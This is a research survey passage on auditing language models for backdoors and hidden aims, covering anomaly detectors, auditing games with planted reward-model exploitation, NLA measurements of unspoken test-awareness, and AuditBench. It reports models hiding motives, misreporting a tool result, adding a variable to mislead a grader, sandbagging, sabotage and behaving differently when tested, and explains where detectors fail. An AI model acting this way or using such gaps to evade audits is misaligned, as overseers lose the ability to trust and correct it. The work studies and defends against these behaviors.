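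The researchers also calculated that a worst-case claim requires 31,236 random inputs, which give 99.9% confidence in an upper bound on the 99.9th percentile of the KL divergence. But that bound leaves out the worst 1 in 1,000 inputs, and the coding assistant's trigger is ten times rarer than that. A sample of about 30,000 random tokens has a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, so the maximum KL divergence in the sample could reveal it. Sampling can't reveal the trigger if the source of the samples never contains it.

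Researchers can instead choose inputs on which a failure would matter, and this changes which explanations score well. If half of the test tokens were affected, omitting the coding assistant's security hole would worsen the output score by an average of 2.5 nats. In April 2024, Anthropic found that on coding questions with and without the trigger, the direction of greatest variance in a backdoored model's middle layers corresponded to whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability. That state would contribute nothing to explained variance on ordinary text.

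This made it easy to detect. The researchers computed the difference between the activations for "no" and "yes" as answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" The resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the bad behavior from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text contained the trigger or any code. They were cautious about the result because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The backdoor training may have made the state unusually prominent, and a model that became deceptive naturally might not have such a state. The probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so it can detect that the model is about to misbehave but can't find a backdoor beforehand.

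### Using the mismatch as a warning

A mismatch between explanation and network can be a warning of hidden behavior, as well as a defect in the explanation, if the explanation fits ordinary inputs so well that a poor fit on a new one is surprising. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this idea to build a detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't set off the hidden behavior, so the clean model never learns it. The researchers then look for new prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

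One backdoored model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above, even though neither triggered the response. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could therefore have worked towards it from these related subjects. The method gave a signal for all eight backdoored models tested, but only a weak one for political censorship in two Chinese models. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to a trigger, which made the test easier.

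A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no nearby subjects. The activations still differed sharply when the trigger was present, but the method probably won't help an auditor find it. A trigger can be as hard to guess as a password, so a clean result on any set of inputs doesn't prove that a model has no hidden response.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports a related signal from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse dictionary. In a small backdoored model, the crosscoder's features interacted more strongly on trigger tokens than on most other tokens, even though its training data did not contain the trigger.

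These methods resemble mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a network produced an output in its normal way. ARC's original example is a network that predicts what security cameras will show. Normally a diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault, but it would also appear if a thief had tampered with the cameras. The method is to find what explains the prediction in trusted cases, then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. ARC was still trying to formalize the notion of explanation this requires, and suggested causal scrubbing as one candidate.

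Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid the need for an explicit explanation:

1. Collect some inputs on which the network is known to work normally.
2. Make many copies of the network with slightly different parameters.
3. For each copy, measure the loss on the trusted inputs and on the original network's answer to a new input.
4. Flag the new input if its loss doesn't rise and fall with the trusted losses.

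If two answers depend on the same parameters, changing those parameters should affect both. The test measures only outputs, but it does so after changing the parameters, so it can distinguish mechanisms that give the same answer in the original network.

When the trigger was a fixed phrase in Gemma 2 2B, four detectors that read activations reached an AUROC of 0.94–0.97 once the backdoor was well established, and the new method reached 1.00. When the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the activation-based detectors scored only 0.45–0.76, where 0.5 is chance, and the new method scored 0.98. The new method also worked on a model trained to make its activations look normal, though it takes more compute than reading activations. For natural differences in method, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found that detectors using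 internal features distinguished Alice-like from Bob-like behavior well on some tasks but not on others.

All of these detectors need the triggered input. ARC expected detection with that input to be far easier than finding a backdoor without it. The detectors also depend on the model's internal computation being normal on the trusted examples, which good outputs can't establish. If the paperclip-maximizing video predictor made every trusted prediction in order to survive, that motive would count as normal, and the detector would have nothing to flag during training. ARC hopes the switch to deliberately wrong answers would register as an anomaly in time for people to shut the system down and retrain it, but acknowledges that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

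## What have safety audits found with each kind of evidence?

An alignment audit searches a model for hidden or unwanted behavior, and Anthropic runs such audits before releasing new Claude models. Auditors can study the model's outputs, activations and training data. They usually can't tell what they have missed, because nobody has a list of a real model's flaws. Researchers therefore compare methods in auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group, or an AI agent, tries to find it.

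### A model that exploits its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make systematic errors, and a chatbot could raise its score by exploiting them instead of helping the user. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 this motive in three stages:

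1. They trained it on text that included invented documents about a study from the University of Oxford. The fictional study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and left out the other five.
3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal what it was doing.

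Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) followed a similar procedure with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their model also began to act on preferences that its training text described but that it had never practiced, which suggests it had learned the general aim and not just a set of habits.

In ordinary conversation, an auditor may notice the model's habits, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, but not learn the aim behind them. Before the third stage of training, an automated interrogator could get the replicated model to attribute its habits to errors in reward models. After that stage, the interrogator almost never succeeded, even when the researchers told it the model's secret.

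### Four teams and an automated auditor

Four teams of researchers investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Since the successful teams could also search the data, and only one team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show that reading activations made the difference.

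Marks and colleagues also found evidence in the model's outputs. When they had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model errors. The figure was 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person text about an assistant. Neither technique worked on the replicated model after its third stage of training, so an auditor can't rely on them.

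A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyze its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

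Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and search of the training data were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the SAE helped only when its training data included the invented documents, and that agents with an SAE trained on other text failed. One worry is that the successful SAE worked as a complicated search engine for the incriminating documents. Another is that SAEs tend to miss rare concepts, which could include the motive.

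The replication is a partial exception. Its researchers used an SAE trained on the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the documents, and found a feature that was active both on the invented documents and whenever the flawed model showed one of its habits. In the original model, however, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers also found it using prompts from their own training data, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know the answer.

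### Finding the motive without the training data

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game with an NLA, training it and a comparison SAE only on generic data. But the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, as it would in a real audit, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, use the NLA or the SAE, and search some or all of the training data. It had to report the root cause of the misbehavior and as many of the odd habits as it could find. A report won if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, so a list of habits was not enough. The researchers adapted this rule from Bricken's game but added credit for evidence from the model's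 internals, which the old rule had undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it favors tools like the NLA.

According to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the response, which labeled the habit as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not reliably raise the success rate in any version of the test. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

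A 13% chance of winning is low for one run, but auditors can repeat the run. If runs were independent, 20 runs would have a 94% chance of at least one win, compared with less than 46% if the rate were below 3%. But about 17 of the 20 reports would still be wrong or incomplete, and in a real audit nobody would know which ones.

The result also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers trained this NLA just before the midpoint of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in the main evaluations of Claude NLAs, produced explanations that covered specific habits but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick, so the 12–15% partly reflects what researchers had learned from solving the game before.

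Plain text search worked very well when it covered the right data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. For them the NLA was almost a distraction. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the flaw came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The NLA helped those agents connect the habits to a cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more habits.

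### Unspoken suspicions of being tested

Anthropic has also used NLAs to check whether its models suspect they are being tested without saying so. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass safety audits and still misbehave in use.

One test checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

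To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model judge the NLA's description of each. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark, they counted the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive actions while coding, although it never said so. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never expressed suspicion.

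Nobody can observe directly what the model believes, so the researchers made three changes that ought to affect it:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use, where suspicion should be rarer. It generally was.
- They steered the model with a direction computed from a prompt about being tested and a matching control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, the NLA measure rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it.
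- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be noise.

These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation. The first and third comparisons change the text as well as the model's presumed beliefs. A verbalizer would produce the same pattern if it only inferred from traces of the text that the text looked like a test. Steering avoids this problem by changing the activations directly. However, the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may partly have described the added direction.

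The percentages also depend heavily on the number of tokens checked, so they can't be read as the model's own estimate of the chance that it is being tested. Suppose the judge would flag 0.35% of all tokens, independently of one another. Checking 10 tokens per transcript would then give a rate of 3%, checking 50 would give 16%, and checking 500 would give 83%. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion, because 50 random tokens often miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. Even the descriptions of tokens next to such remarks didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

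An auditor could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. This is simpler, but the question may lead the model to connect clues it had not connected during the conversation, and a deceptive model could lie. Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

Anthropic's newer measurements try to capture whether a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated affects what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect the suspicion to a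 specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, either in direction or in size. The objection seems right, since readings of activations did not help predict changes in behavior in the CHIVE experiments. Suppressing the suspicion by steering and measuring whether the model then behaves worse would be a more direct test.

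### From odd behavior to its cause

Auditors often notice a problem in a model's behavior first and then look inside the model for an explanation. In automated conversations, they found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In the rigged-tool case mentioned earlier, the right answer was 491, but the tool returned 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, even though its instructions were to report results accurately.

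The transcript shows that the model misreported the tool's result, but not whether it planned to deceive the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to hide it.

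An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. The graph did not test whether the model had planned to deceive. The evidence against a plan is weak. The NLA's earlier descriptions didn't mention one, but on the blackmail test such descriptions missed suspicions the model had openly stated.

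Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the researchers found the cause in the training data. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model began to write in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. One user's message included the word "vodka", but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

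This is better evidence than another description of an activation, because anyone with access to the data can check it. But it doesn't show that the researchers needed an NLA to think of the cause, since language models could often guess the causes in such case studies from only a description of the behavior.

In one case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the outputs alone revealed most of the problem. The model was told not to use macros in a coding task, but it used one and added a variable, No_macro_used, set to True. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model added the variable to mislead whoever graded the task.

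One reason to start with behavior is the compute needed to describe activations. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors then need a way to choose which activations to describe, and behavior can't guide that choice if the model behaves normally throughout the audit.

### What prompting found in 56 models

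In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on many more planted flaws, but they did not test NLAs. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 resulting models 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

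With ordinary chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The models rarely confessed, but they often didn't need to, because behaviors such as flattery and self-promotion are visible in normal answers. The three best tools also relied only on outputs. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts for the target:

| What the target model had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
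| Write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continue an answer whose first words the helper had chosen | 51.6% |

When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. The agent often didn't use them, or supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Five other tools read or altered activations. They included an SAE, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. The next table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent had one of these tools as well as chat:

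| How the model learned the behavior | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From example conversations | +0.9 | −3.8 |

The hardest models were those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

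Some tools worked well on individual models, which is not visible in the averages. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of governments raised this to 8, and an activation oracle raised it to 14, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No activation tool helped the agent find this, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

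The comparison is somewhat unfair to the activation tools. The SAE and the oracle read activations from only 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behavior that needs a special context, while the helper model could write prompts to suit the agent's current hypothesis. The agent also failed to follow up on some good evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code, so a better investigator might learn more from the same readings.

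Tools can also mislead an investigator. Steering the models towards honesty made them claim flaws they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. When given summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that talks with a model at length, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, and the agent relied on them too much instead of exploring for itself.

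Automated conversations have nonetheless become an important part of real audits. A second agent by Bricken and colleagues holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. In the audit of the Claude 4 models, it uncovered a "spiritual bliss" state that the system card describes. Behavior outside an audit can also affect a safety assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the alignment risk as low rather than very low, citing disclosures of incidents.

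Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit process on models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence that the process would catch a model that conceals its aims. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that access to outputs alone was not enough in a 2025 auditing game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on tests than it could.

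### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Most of these success rates come from models that researchers trained to have a particular flaw. Such training leaves readable traces in the activations, which may have inflated the rates. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an agent given five prompts and comparisons of the activations before and after fine-tuning identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. It identified the subject for 82% with the comparisons alone, but for only 39% with 50 prompts and no comparisons.

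The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example has the same theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation that carried the trace with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests the trace was interfering with those predictions.

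Training a model broadly to be a chatbot left few or no traces. Adding even one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents on average could no longer identify the subject. The added text sometimes made the models learn the intended false facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planted flaw was weaker.

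Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit for this reason, and their results fit the objection. Activation tools helped most on models trained on documents, and little or not at all on the others. But the objection also applies to evidence from outputs. Having a model continue plain text worked in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker training against confessing, probably because the task resembled their training. The traces therefore make both kinds of audit look better than they might be on a real model.

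The NLA audit didn't compare the flawed model with an earlier version, so it didn't use the same traces directly, but it had a related advantage. The invented documents gave the model's motive a name, a list of symptoms and a source, and the winning descriptions used that vocabulary. A motive that emerged during ordinary training might have no such label, and a verbalizer would have to describe something the model had never read about.

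The best example so far of NLAs succeeding outside the games is the language switching in Opus 4.6, a flaw that nobody planted. But the flaw came from a batch of training examples with a consistent error, and it was obvious from the model's answers. A better test of whether the method can find a hidden aim would be to repeat the NLA audit on a model whose training mixed the revealing documents with much more unrelated text, and included no document describing the model's motive.
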